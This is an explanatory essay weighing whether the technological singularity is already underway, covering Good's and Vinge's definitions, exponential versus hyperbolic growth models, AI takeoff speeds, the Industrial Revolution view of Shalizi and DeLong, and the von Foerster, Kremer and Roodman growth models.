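# Is the technological singularity already underway, or only a gradual trend?

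## What a singularity is, and what it means to call one gradual

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange to predict by earlier methods. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, usually through machines that take over the work of improving machines. For decades people argued about whether and when such a point would come. More recently, they have begun to argue about whether it has already come. Some writers place the singularity in the Industrial Revolution, some describe a process that has been building for centuries, and some say that AI set it off in the mid-2020s. Others disagree, either because they see only the ordinary, gradual growth of technology or because they expect a sharp break that has not happened yet.

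Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means, though part of it is about facts. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) identifies nine meanings of the term in the literature and notes that many authors mix several of them. Three matter most for whether a singularity can already be underway.

### Three meanings of one word

The best-known meaning comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".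 Later writers call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces their more capable successors. Good thought someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date. It leaves open how long each cycle takes and how much capability each one adds.

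The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its second meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word in a remark about ever faster technical progress, but thought that von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030.

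This second meaning is partly about forecasters. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the reasoning behind its strongest version. He says that you would have to play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and that you likewise couldn't predict what a mind better than yours at everything will do.

In mathematics, a growth curve has a singularity if its value goes to infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity such as knowledge or output to do this. Sandberg treats such curves as idealisations that are useful because they indicate a time by which something the model leaves out must take over.

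A person can accept one of these meanings and reject another. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends today's trend in computing power to the year 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. This forecaster assumes that prediction still works after that point, contrary to the strong form of Vinge's view. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which Good's argument gives reason to doubt. Evidence of long, smooth acceleration is therefore not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion.

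### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let X be whatever is growing: population, output, computing speed. Growth is exponential when the rate of increase is proportional to X itself:

dX/dt = kX, which gives X(t) = X₀e^(kt)

Here X₀ is the starting value and k sets the speed. The doubling time is constant, about 0.69/k. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of an economy growing at 3% a year, which doubles about every 23 years.

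Growth is hyperbolic when a larger X raises the growth rate as well as the amount added. The simplest case is

dX/dt = kX², which gives X(t) = X₀/(1 − kX₀t)

The denominator of that fraction falls to zero at t = 1/(kX₀), where the curve goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The more general equation dX/dt = kXʳ produces a singularity for any exponent r above 1, not only 2, and exponential growth when r = 1.

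Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

dX/dt = kX(1 − X/K)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. The yearly increase peaks when X reaches K/2, and the curve then flattens towards the ceiling K. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if the universe holds a finite number of useful facts. Some authors have used "singularity" for the midpoint of such a curve, when change is fastest.

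Suppose a quantity is 1 today and doubles every 20 years. It reaches 2 in year 20, 4 in year 40, and about a million in year 400, but it never reaches infinity. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on add up to 40 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore occur before year 40, and the quantity passes every finite level by then. Its value in year t is X(t) = 40/(40 − t), which gives 2 in year 20, 4 in year 30 and 8 in year 35.

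Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts a toy model, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which doubling times halve. In the model, AI programs do the research that makes computers faster, and the programs run on those computers. Each time the computers double in speed, the AI programs do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, computer speed becomes infinite after four.

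Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves produce a singularity, though. If successive doublings take 20 years, then 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 and so on, the times also fall towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve does not become infinite at any date. Ord shows that a whole family of curves grows faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would belong to that family if the pattern continued.

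Ord adds a physical condition. Improvement comes in rounds, because each system must be built before it can help build the next. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however large the gains per round. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because designing a new way of making chips can take decades and designing a better training process can take months. Growth might then speed up for a while, settle into a new and much faster exponential, and eventually level off. Even without a singularity, this could be more change than any society has dealt with.

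### Why early data do not settle the matter

The three curves are very hard to tell apart near the start, although their full shapes are easy to distinguish. The table compares the hyperbola from the worked example, multiplied by 100, with an exponential curve and a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 1,000. All three start at the same level and initially grow at 2.5% a year.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
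|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 113 | 113 | 114 |
| 10 | 128 | 128 | 133 |
| 20 | 162 | 165 | 200 |
| 39 | 247 | 265 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 966 | 14,841 | no value after year 40 |

After five years the curves differ by about 1%, less than the error in most historical or economic statistics. By year 20 the hyperbola has clearly separated from the other two, which are still within 2% of each other even though only one of them has an upper limit, at 1,000.

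Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that anyone who predicts an explosion must show that fast growth will last, because rapid growth often slows. World population growth, for example, slowed after Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960. That is fair, but a smooth exponential record does not prove that growth will stay exponential either. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can count for or against an explosion but can neither confirm it nor rule it out, unless one already has good reason to believe in a particular equation.

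Sandberg argues that a model can describe a process well for a long time and fail only near the end, so a hyperbola may still be a good model even though nothing real becomes infinite. Felten comes close to dismissing hyperbolas altogether, writing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under Felten's article, saying that the yearly growth rate of human population had itself risen over history, from about 0.001% to about 1%. He expected limits to end any such rise eventually, but thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates went up very much before then.

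### Continuous, fast, and noticed

People who call a singularity "gradual" may be making any of three separate claims: that change has no jumps, that it takes a long time, or that nobody living through it sees anything unusual.

Whether change is continuous depends on the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from a research group that studies the history of technology, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would suggest. The group measures a discontinuity's size in years of earlier progress. In 2007, chess programs made a jump worth a little over five years. Large jumps are rare. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search through the history of technology, found ten clear jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress and 53 that were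 smaller or less certain.

A continuous process can be very quick. If the hyperbola's first doubling lasts six months instead of 20 years, the whole climb is over in a year, but the curve still passes through every value on the way. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. The post summarises a forecast from the gradual camp, by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

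The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is usually called takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by duration. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano instead proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even in a "slow" takeoff, the economy would grow several times faster than it does today.

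*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a five-year takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test. In this example, AI can replace human labour completely and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 while AI output rises from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300, total output is 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. Total output doubles in the last year alone, after almost doubling over the previous four years. A little growth in human output would complete that earlier doubling.

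In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon therefore prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would tend to finish sooner, because AI would speed up AI research throughout, not only at the end.

In the same figures, total output grows by about 2% in the first year, which nobody would remark on, then by 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Someone who judged by economic growth would have two or three years between the first unusual statistic and an unrecognisable world. Steady progress can also look sudden. Sandberg formalises an idea of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people are poor at telling apart levels below their own, so the machines seem to stand still for years and then leap.

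Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, but he thought the event itself might still surprise even the researchers responsible for it. If he was right, neither widespread talk of a singularity nor a general feeling of normality is good evidence about whether one has started.

### The main positions

The writers in this dispute differ over which meaning they have in mind as well as over the evidence. Their positions come down to six:

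- The singularity is already past. The Industrial Revolution was the break, and people now live on the far side of it.
- It has long been underway. On this view machines and other tools have been helping to make better ones for a very long time, and Good's explosion is this same process. One essay of this kind has the title *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*.
- It began with AI, in the mid-2020s, when AI systems started to do a serious share of intellectual work, including work on AI.
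- Organisations set the pace. Inventions change the world only as quickly as firms and institutions can rearrange themselves around them, so the overall curve stays smooth.
- Collective knowledge is the limit. Magnus Vinding, in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, regards individual cognitive ability as a modest part of what lets people achieve their goals, alongside a vast set of other tools. A cleverer machine would then improve only one part of a very large system.
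- The break is still to come. Good's explosion or Vinge's horizon lies ahead, and the progress made so far, however quick, is only the approach to it.

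## The view that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution

Writers who put the singularity in the past usually cite one very short blog post. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote that the singularity has already happened, that it is usually called the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion". He took six features that people attribute to a future singularity and looked for each in history.

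Shalizi begins with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses fail at long-range forecasts, which is close to what Vinge meant by "singularity". He offers no way to measure this unpredictability, but a reader, Bruce Cohen, suggested one in the comments under Patrick Nielsen Hayden's *Awaiting the owl* (2010), which reprinted the post. Cohen's measure was how far into the future people can look before they know almost nothing. He thought this distance became shorter than a human lifetime at some point in the last three centuries, so that people lived to see how badly their education had prepared them.

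The next three features are easier to accept. Industrialisation disrupted the natural world and how people lived, thought and organised themselves. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of space and time. People also became closely bound up with machines, especially in factories. Shalizi writes only "Check" after each item, so the supporting evidence has to come from other writers.

Shalizi's last two items concern markets and bureaucracies, which he describes as inhuman information-processing systems with a drive to expand. They take the role that superhuman machines usually have in stories about the singularity. Nothing on the list corresponds to Good's intelligence explosion. Shalizi also claims only exponential growth, so his singularity doesn't involve curves that reach infinity.

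### Markets and bureaucracies as information processors

The political scientist Henry Farrell explains this idea plainly in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). In earlier societies, he writes, people mostly dealt with people they knew. They traded in local markets and owed loyalty to a particular lord. Such ties work well in a village but are a poor way to gather the knowledge a large task requires.

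Markets solve part of this problem through prices, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued. A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how anyone mines it. The price condenses knowledge scattered among many people into one number. Bureaucracies do something similar with categories and statistics. The anthropologist James Scott described how officials replaced detailed local knowledge with simple classifications, which let them tax and organise people they would never meet. Both systems handle more information than any one person in them could understand.

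Both systems also discard information, and this can hurt people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi, takes an example from the historian William Cronon. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago could build a national grain market only by sorting grain into a few broad grades, which let buyers trade without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse grain until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt robbed, but had trouble explaining how. A far worse case comes from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

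Shalizi chose the word "drive" for the way these systems spread because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. He also concedes that they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The grain market suggests how a system can expand without having intentions. Once the large buyers trade by grade, a farmer who wants to reach them has to sell by grade too, and the market grows as each person joins for ordinary reasons.

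### DeLong's dates and figures

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) argued that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, but that from about 1750 economic change became fast enough to drive the rest of history. In his account, the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. When he later reposted the essay, he added a preface that dates the singularity itself from 1776 to 1914.

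Much of his evidence is about work. Through most of history, typical people farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built. In the richest cities of 2013 only a small and shrinking share did such work, and most of those who still worked in farming, mining or manufacturing were controlling machines. Others taught, nursed, entertained, did research, or handled the paperwork and negotiation that a worldwide division of labour requires. Most of the world had not got that far, and only a tenth of its people lived in countries where average income exceeded $20,000 a year.

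DeLong also tries to measure the change with an index of the value of all the useful technical and organisational ideas that the world economy has put into practice. The table gives his doubling times from *Slouching Tweetstorm*, a commentary on his history of the twentieth century, and the number of doublings they imply.

| Period | Doubling time of useful ideas | Doublings in the period |
|---|---|---|
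| Before 1500 | about 2,000 years | |
| 1500–1770 | about 500 years | about half |
| 1770–1870 | about 150 years | about two-thirds |
| 1870–2010 | about 35 years | more than 4 |

Useful ideas grew by about 0.45% a year in the century before 1870 and 2.1% a year afterwards. By 2010, DeLong estimates, the index had risen 21.5-fold, and one worker could do what had taken twenty in 1870. Income did not rise as much, because six times as many people had to share the world's land and other resources. DeLong allows for this by dividing by the square root of population growth:

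21.5 / √6 ≈ 8.8

World income per head was therefore about 8.8 times its 1870 level, or roughly $11,000 a year. DeLong calls these "extremely rough guesses that only a foolhardy idiot would commit himself to".

Under the same rule, if income depends on the square root of population, income per head grows at the growth rate of useful ideas minus half the rate of population growth. With ideas growing at 0.45% a year, population growth of 0.9% would cancel the gain. DeLong therefore thinks that steam power and textile machinery might have left most people close to subsistence. The world today might then have had five billion people and the technology of about 1895. He thinks the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and full globalisation prevented this when they arrived around 1870.

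This supports Shalizi's emphasis on large organisations but fits badly with his end date of 1918. About two-thirds of the growth in useful ideas since 1870, measured in doublings, came after that date. *Slouching Towards Utopia* (DeLong, 2023) describes an economy whose foundations changed every generation, with mass production by 1936, mass consumption and suburbs by 1969, and microelectronics by 2002. The singularity could have ended in 1918 only if it was the arrival of the new systems rather than the growth that followed.

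DeLong (2017), in *Rethinking Productivity Growth*, puts typical income between 7000 BC and AD 1500 at under $1.50 a day in today's terms. About 7% of the world's people were still that poor in 2017. In *How Much Wealthier Are We Today than Our Counterparts of the Past*, he cites figures from the statistics site Gapminder for income per head in the United States of $2,000 in 1800, $5,500 in 1870 and $64,000 recently. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 40 years in 1800 to 78, and in India from about 25 to 70.

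The timing of the acceleration is reasonably secure, though the exact income levels are not. According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which presents a database of historical incomes, there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy accelerated only after that year. No official statistics fully cover output before 1900, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. For earlier periods, researchers often have to estimate output from wages and the size of towns.

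### Large AI models as the newest such system

In 2025 Shalizi and Farrell, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, applied this way of thinking to AI in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that large models resemble writing and print, because they let people use what other people have learned, and also markets and bureaucracies, because they reorganise that information as well as storing it. On this view, the models are not intelligent agents in the making.

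A language model estimates which words are likely to follow others in an enormous body of human writing. This produces a compressed, imperfect summary of that writing, as a price does of supply and demand. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

The four authors think large models might matter as much as print, markets and bureaucracies, which were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi call AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" and write that the singularity "began two centuries ago". Shalizi had said in his original post that the singularity was over by 1918, so the essay brings him closer to people who think a singularity is still underway.

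The comparison with markets weakens if AI becomes more than a tool for passing human knowledge around. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle explore the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals, as people do. In March 2025 they judged that existing systems were very far from this, and that making large models larger would not change it. These claims are about AI engineering, so later systems could prove them wrong, but the history of markets cannot settle them.

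DeLong is less sure that AI is like the older systems. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) calls markets, bureaucracies, corporations and professions "slow-AI", and suggests that the new systems differ in being fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. Autonomy would be the largest difference. Shalizi notes in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas an autonomous AI system might not need people.

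### Whether the argument changes the subject

The main objection to Shalizi's view is that it leaves out superhumanity, which Vinge called "the essence of the Singularity". By that definition, the Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, however much it changed the world.

One reply is that groups already have superhuman intelligence, since no individual could work out all the prices in a modern economy. Vinge thought that large computer networks might become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, and suggested treating the activity of a well-connected team as a "combination organism". AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* cites Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from many minds working together, and from better thinking. Corporations come closest to the second kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems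 much more powerful than any present human group.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from an online reference work on AI, gives reasons to doubt that corporations are much like superintelligences. Groups do best when they can divide a task into many parts. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. A company also thinks no faster than its employees, and it can't redesign their brains, which do almost all of its thinking.

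The market is a stronger example than the company, since no individual could do its job, but it still doesn't produce the intelligence explosion Good described. The industrial research laboratory was, in effect, an invention for making inventions, and the growth rate in DeLong's figures more than quadrupled after it appeared. If an intelligence explosion had begun, even better methods of invention should have followed at shrinking intervals and kept raising the rate. DeLong's figures show one large increase in 1870 and then an average of about 2% a year for 140 years. He also thinks the leading economies failed to return to their earlier pace after 2010.

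Shalizi has to assume that a singularity is defined by what happens to human life, whatever the cause. He doesn't need the claim about superhuman groups, and he can't easily use it, because he and Farrell both deny that markets and bureaucracies are intelligent in the ordinary sense. Vinge's defenders have to assume that the cause matters, that a mind better than ours could do things no number of cooperating people could, and that someone can build such a mind. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution, which Shalizi calls the singularity, is a different event from the one Vinge meant.

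Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, rejects the label on other grounds, arguing that history contains no strict singularities. The Industrial Revolution came in waves, politics and resources limited it, and societies eventually learned to govern it through new institutions. Shalizi can fairly answer that modern bureaucracies, which are on his list, were among those institutions. An observer in 1750 would hardly have been reassured to learn that order would return under a kind of state that did not yet exist.

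### Whether a past singularity makes another less likely

Farrell writes that anyone who properly understands markets and bureaucracies will stop worrying about a future singularity, because machine-learning systems are no more or less likely to rise up against people than those older systems are.

That doesn't follow from the likeness alone. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized a similar argument in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared superintelligent AI with runaway capitalism. Alexander points out that stars resemble fusion power plants because both work by the same mechanism, but nobody takes this as proof that fusion plants will never exist, and if anything, stars are evidence that fusion works.

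Several readers of Nielsen Hayden's post thought a past singularity made further ones more likely. One compared history to ice that melts into water and later boils into steam, with new rules after each change. Language, farming and writing might count as earlier such changes, and the Industrial Revolution might seem larger only because it is more recent. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that the economist Robin Hanson's idea of history as a series of growth modes similarly implies that a new and much faster one could come.

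DeLong leans the other way and suspects that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason endorsed Shalizi's post almost word for word and added that innovation had been slower in the past half-century than in any other half-century since the late eighteenth century. Mason gives no measure for this, and a slow half-century would not rule out a fast one afterwards.

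On balance, the Industrial Revolution makes another great transformation somewhat more likely, because it shows that one can happen. It is weak evidence about superhuman machines, since the nineteenth century had none, but better evidence about the speed of change. Even in DeLong's fast period, useful ideas took about 35 years to double, partly because people had to learn and staff each new system. AI that depends on people at every step would probably face the same delay, but the nineteenth century offers no precedent for AI that does not.

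## The view that population and output have been heading for infinity

Shalizi and DeLong treat the Industrial Revolution as a break with everything before it. Other writers see it as part of a much longer acceleration, in which the growth rates of the world's population and output rose with their size. This is hyperbolic growth, and hyperbolas fitted to the historical figures usually reach infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century. On this view, the approach to a mathematical singularity has taken thousands of years and should be ending about now.

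### The 1960 equation

The idea became famous through a short article in *Science*. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population, and the fitted curve went to infinity in late 2026.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might differ from flies because people communicate. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, and a population that cooperates closely enough is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

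(1/N) dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another estimate. The best fit was

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

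Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. Estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But if the equation is extended backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it can't hold for all of the past.

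### How the prediction fared

For the start of 1960, 66.87 years before t₀, the equation gives

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 66.87^0.99 ≈ 2.8 billion

The actual figure was roughly 3 billion, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, so the equation was about 7% too low. For the start of 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 6.87^0.99 ≈ 26.6 billion

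That is more than three times too high. Even in 2023, the world had only 8.06 billion people, according to the World Bank data in Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. On 13 November 2026, it had around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

Writers disagree about when the equation failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, and Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay by Scott Alexander, puts it in 1961. The first two dates are compatible, because the growth rate fell below the equation's before the total did. The equation implies growth of 0.99/(t₀ − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.7% in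 1968 and 2.1% by 1980. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then declined, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). So the population grew faster than the equation required in the 1960s. By 1980 it was growing more slowly, but it was already above the curve and stayed there until about 1993. Alexander's date of 1961 is too early for the equation's failure, though it is close to the turning point in birth rates.

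Yakovenko, a physicist, has refitted the curve with population data up to 2023. A hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, with its singularity in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which would have produced only about 0.8 billion people by now if it had continued. After 2000 the population falls below the hyperbola, and Yakovenko fits the data with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. DeGeurin's figure, which comes from the United Nations, is already above that peak. The World Bank's totals are slightly lower, but the peak still looks too low or too early.

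The exact day in the 1960 article was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the error margin ran from 2021 to 2032. The year was conditional. The article says that population will approach infinity *if* it keeps growing as it had for two thousand years, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster. Rocha writes that von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to rely on a model whose rules never change, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them.

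The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen objected, in Gibbs's report, that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but hardly of the article, which called for cutting the birth rate by about half. As Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. This fall happened without any worldwide peoplo-stat.

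### Why a larger population grew faster

Coalitions explain the curve only loosely. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave economists a more definite mechanism, and *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) describes it in two steps.

The first step is that more people have more ideas. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so a discovery can help a large population as easily as a small one. Let A be the level of technology. If everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage, then technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

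(1/A) dA/dt = gN

The second step comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology produced more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until income fell back to subsistence. In the simplest case the land can support a population proportional to technology, N = cA. Population and technology then have the same growth rate, so

(1/N) dN/dt = gN, or dN/dt = gN²

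This is the equation of a hyperbola. More people have more ideas, those ideas make it possible to feed more people, and the growth rate rises each time the cycle repeats. The curve reaches infinity even if the growth rate isn't exactly proportional to N, as long as it rises as N^B with B above zero.

Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Using the figures up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison supports the first step of the mechanism without relying on the shape of one worldwide curve.

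The next table shows the growth rates implied by Kremer's population figures, as DeLong (1998) reports them.

| Period | Population at start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
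| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |

Growth tends to rise with population, but only roughly. The first millennium AD had far more people than the millennium before, yet growth fell by almost two-thirds. The long, smooth rise that the theory predicts appears only after about AD 1000.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The second step of the mechanism, in which more output leads to more people, no longer holds. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. In the industrial countries, families began having fewer children as they grew richer around 1880.

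In the equations, this removes the link N = cA. If the population levels off, gN becomes a constant, and technology grows exponentially instead of hyperbolically.

Alexander applies this to the whole economy. In his account, the doubling time of world output shrank for thousands of years, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960. His subtitle calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. Machines had partly made up for the missing people, because one worker with a tractor can do the work of many. But "tractors can't invent things", Alexander writes, so machines raised output without adding inventors.

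Alexander credits most of these ideas to Paul Christiano, who also doubts that the Industrial Revolution was a break. Christiano suggests that total output stayed on its old hyperbola. In his account, technology began to improve faster than people could have children, perhaps around 1650 in England, and from then on growth raised incomes as well as population. The nineteenth century would then look revolutionary in income per person even though total output was following its usual course. Alexander finds this fascinating, but admits that it depends on judging a lot of heavily transformed graphs by eye.

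*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) offers some support for this view. It fits world output from AD 1 to 1973 with a steeper curve than population, one that has the square of the years remaining until the curve reaches infinity in its denominator. We would expect this squared curve if output per person had risen in step with population.

### Roodman's model of world output

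The researcher David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how well a single curve explains economic history once chance is taken seriously. His series for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion. That is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. In rough form, his equation is

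growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is output, s sets the speed and δ allows for steady outside gains or losses, such as the wearing out of buildings. B does the same job as in Kremer's test, but for output instead of population. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving δ aside, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

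The random term is new, and it lets each shock carry forward. A plague that cuts output in one century also lowers the growth rate in the next, and an early invention speeds up later growth. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between the curve and the data as separate errors. Roodman modeled the shocks with the branch of calculus that economists use to price stock options.

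He then simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BC. Among the first twenty, one reached infinity before 3000 BC, and others had not done so by AD 5000. The simulations closely matched real history, which ran mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Infinity remained almost certain in the model even with chance added, though Roodman had hoped it would become a mere possibility. Starting from the 2019 level of output, the model's median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

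Such a small probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman found evidence that the model is partly wrong. He fitted it to data up to a certain date, used it to predict the next data point, and repeated this for successive dates through history. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecast from earlier data, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Since 1990, four values in a row have been low relative to the forecasts. The model therefore underpredicts the industrial take-off and overpredicts recent growth.

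World output has recently grown much more slowly than the hyperbola implies. On a hyperbola of this kind, the growth rate is about 1/(B × years remaining). With B at 0.55 and 27 years remaining, the rate for 2020 would be 6.7% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

Roodman still takes the model seriously, because steady growth also rests on a weak point, an unexplained assumption. In the standard growth theory of the economist Robert Solow, growth is steady because the theory assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate. Roodman shows what happens if technology also grows through reinvestment. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and reinvests enough to double everything in a generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it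 again, to 4. In the next generation reinvestment is four times as large, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. If technology had stayed at its first level, output would have gone 1, 2, 4, which is exponential growth.

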